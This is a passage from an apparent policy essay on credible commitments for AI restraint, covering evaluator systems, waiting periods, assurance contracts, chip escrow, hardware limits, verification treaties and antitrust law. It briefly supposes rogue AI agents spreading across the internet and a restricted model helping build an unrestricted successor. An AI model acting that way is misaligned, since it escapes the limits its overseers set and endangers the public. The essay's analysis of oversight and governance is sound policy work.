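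Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, while a company can send away evaluators it has invited or choose lenient ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants to prevent this "evaluator shopping" through a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. The evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies. Even good evaluators can only report a breach, so someone else has to punish it.

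### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed waiting period would bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger model to improve later models. A set number of days leaves less room for argument than a promise to be careful, and the company's records would show what the model had been doing.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of different promises. The table gives the median estimates, which are very uncertain.

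| Promise | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
| A wait of 14 days, as in Anthropic's trial, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| Starting one pre-training run 6 weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

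Postponing a training run by six weeks sounds like a bigger sacrifice than waiting 14 days, but it would delay dangerous AI much less. An audience that judged promises by how dramatic they sounded would therefore reward the less effective promise.

A company could avoid the waiting period by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities." Lifland's estimate doesn't account for this, since it assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. Auditors would also have to decide which of a model's tasks counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait of perhaps nine months, under which the public could probably use a new model before the company used it for its own research.

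### Pledges that wait for other signatures

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, returning everyone's money if a project misses its target.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, are in a race like the harder example. Each gets 6 if all three stop. A company that stops while any other races gets 2. A company that races gets 7 if both others stop, and 4 otherwise. They can sign a contract to stop, with a penalty of 3 for any signatory that races, but it takes effect only if all three sign. Once the contract is in effect, A gets 6 by stopping with the others and 4 (7 minus the penalty) by racing alone, so it stops. The table shows whether A should sign.

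| What B and C do | A signs | A does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign | All stop, and A gets 6 | All race, and A gets 4 |
| Only one signs, or neither | All race, and A gets 4 | All race, and A gets 4 |

Signing can raise A's payoff by 2 and can't lower it, even if A doubts that the others will sign. This is much better for A than the one-sided pledge in the race example, which left it with a payoff of 2.

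The contract would fail if it took effect after only two signatures. If B and C had signed, A would do better to stay out and race alone for a payoff of 7. If only B had signed, A's signature would commit both of them while C raced, leaving A with 2 instead of 4. Each company would face the same choice, so none would have a reason to sign.

The threshold has to include every company that could exploit the others' restraint. If a fourth company raced on, perhaps in China, the three signatories would each get a payoff of 2. But a threshold that high also lets any one company block the agreement or demand better terms. Signing may also involve legal and negotiation costs. If these come to 0.2 for company A, signing is worthwhile only if the chance that both others will sign is above 10 percent. The penalty must also be large enough to deter cheating. If it were 0.5 instead of 3, a signatory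 could get 6.5 by cheating.

Employees could help penalize an AI company for breaking a pledge of restraint. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies contracts that keep signatures secret until enough people have signed, then publish all the names together. If too few sign, nobody finds out who did. Engineers could use such a contract to announce that they would resign if their company broke its pledge. Each could sign without the risk of being the only name on the list.

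The signers would have to trust whoever kept the list. Some people might also sign in bad faith and withdraw their support once the names came out, so Cashman recommends setting the threshold higher than the number of names needed. In his numerical example, the list has only a small advantage over speaking openly, with people joining once an index of favorable conditions reaches 0.618 instead of 0.643.

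### Chips as a deposit

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest consider using escrow to back an American promise not to use powerful AI to destroy other countries. The deposit is a reducible cost, since the owner can recover it by keeping the promise, and negotiators could in principle make it as large as they liked.

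If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that it could instead keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control. Because it could use them remotely over a network, it would never need to take them home, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke the promise.

The right amount would be hard to choose, and the United States might have to add to the deposit as its economy grew. Today's chips would also be worth little in ten years, so the owner would have to keep replacing them to maintain the value.

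The owner might take the deposit back by force. A country strong enough to dominate its rivals could probably overpower the host too. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike both targets at once.

Theft would be less of a problem with a company's deposit, since a company has no army to seize it back. An AI company that put several billion dollars in escrow would have much more to lose than the $1 million fine under California's SB 53. But it would still race if it expected to gain more than the deposit.

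### Removing the option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a promise very difficult or impossible to break. A developer could try to train its AI systems to refuse any request to attack another country's sovereignty, or chipmakers could build limits into the hardware. If these limits held, a shift in power would not weaken them, and enforcing the promise would not require punishment.

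But developers cannot yet train AI systems to refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo that training. The necessary chips might take several years to develop. A restricted model could also help build an unrestricted successor, or do ordinary scientific research that someone else used to make a weapon.

Simple limits are easier to trust. A missile that disables itself over foreign territory needs only location data, but one that fires only in self-defense needs a way to determine who started the war, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to feed it false information.

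### Law

A law can set a precise rule and give someone the power to punish a breach. California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company wants federal law to also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's plan includes fines for false statements and government power to block risky models. A law also applies to all companies in the country, so a careful one does not fall behind its domestic competitors.

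A government can write a promise of restraint into law, but the next government can change that law. In January 2025, for example, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, which contained the first AI threshold based on computing power, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but a foreign government could not enforce it in an American court if the United States abused its lead.

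Congress could make such abuse politically riskier by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would matter a great deal. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That bill might not have covered an attack with AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

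### What outsiders can see

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that it is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced models. Inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. If the chips reported their own location, inspectors could visit less often.

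Counting chips does not show whether a data center is using them to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* gives this distinction as an example of what verification should be able to establish. The technology still needs work, and IFP recommends testbeds, prizes and building a fully verifiable data center.

A promise to build AI slowly is easier to check than a promise about how to use it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors checking a slowdown could concentrate on large data centers rather than drones.

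AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to a rival's progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Progress may also come in sudden bursts at many sites. Governments could see a bid for superintelligence in chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

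The article is about countries spying on each other, so its warnings apply less to countries that have agreed to inspections. But inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips, so they could miss a better algorithm that needs no new chips.

### Two plans for a verified slowdown

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek needed for R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs between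 10²² and 10²⁴.

The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep together more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Running at half their top speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

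As algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. The draft therefore also bans some research, and that ban would be much harder to check than the limit on chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of stopping work on it indefinitely. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites, after one or two years of developing the technology. One of the plan's authors told Axios' *First look* that companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' work. The plan aims to be "trustless,"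 which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, means that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to.

The missing 1.5 percent could matter, because 150,000 out of 10 million chips would escape tracking. If they were all H100s in one secret data center, they could pass the draft treaty's upper limit in about four hours. But that data center would need roughly 200 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. The same chips scattered across thousands of offices would be much less dangerous.

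Critics of Plan A mostly doubt that it is politically feasible. *AI 2040* objects that the plan makes computing visible without saying how the United States and China would decide what to do with it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. A deal that kept America far ahead would look like containment to Beijing. Inspections would let each country check whether the other was complying, but they wouldn't make the terms attractive.

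### When the facts change

All these designs take away freedom that the promiser may later have good reason to use. Suppose rogue AI agents are spreading across the internet and a company's newest model is the best tool for catching them. A nine-month wait could prevent the company from using it to develop better defenses. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but only if companies could not easily abuse them.

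Automatic penalties make mistakes more dangerous. Patell and Guest discuss systems that would disable a country's military data centers if it attacked first. A false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy might forge the evidence that triggers the penalty. Their closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result. So even an automatic penalty can depend on governments willing to carry it out.

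A more flexible rule would limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and a company that made its systems safer could move faster. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle but worries that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use their judgments against a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but harder to manipulate.

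The best compromise is probably to allow exceptions but have someone other than the promiser grant them. In the draft treaty, the United States and China would have to agree on any change to the thresholds. A company could similarly give its evaluators the power to approve an early end to a pause. The company would keep some flexibility but could not drop its promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

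### Competition law

Joint pledges face a separate legal problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a contract among three AI companies to stop training stronger models looks much like such an agreement. In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. A lawsuit chatbot subscribers filed that month may show how broadly the law applies.

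Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

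Under antitrust law, companies can still jointly ask Congress for legislation, and each can admit evaluators or put money in escrow on its own. Common testing standards are also usually safer than a joint limit on output. The simplest way to avoid the antitrust problem would be a law ordering the slowdown, because the companies would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

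Encouragement from the White House might not protect an AI company from antitrust liability if it slowed down alongside its rivals because of the September accord. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline together to raise prices, rejecting their argument that federal officials had known and approved.
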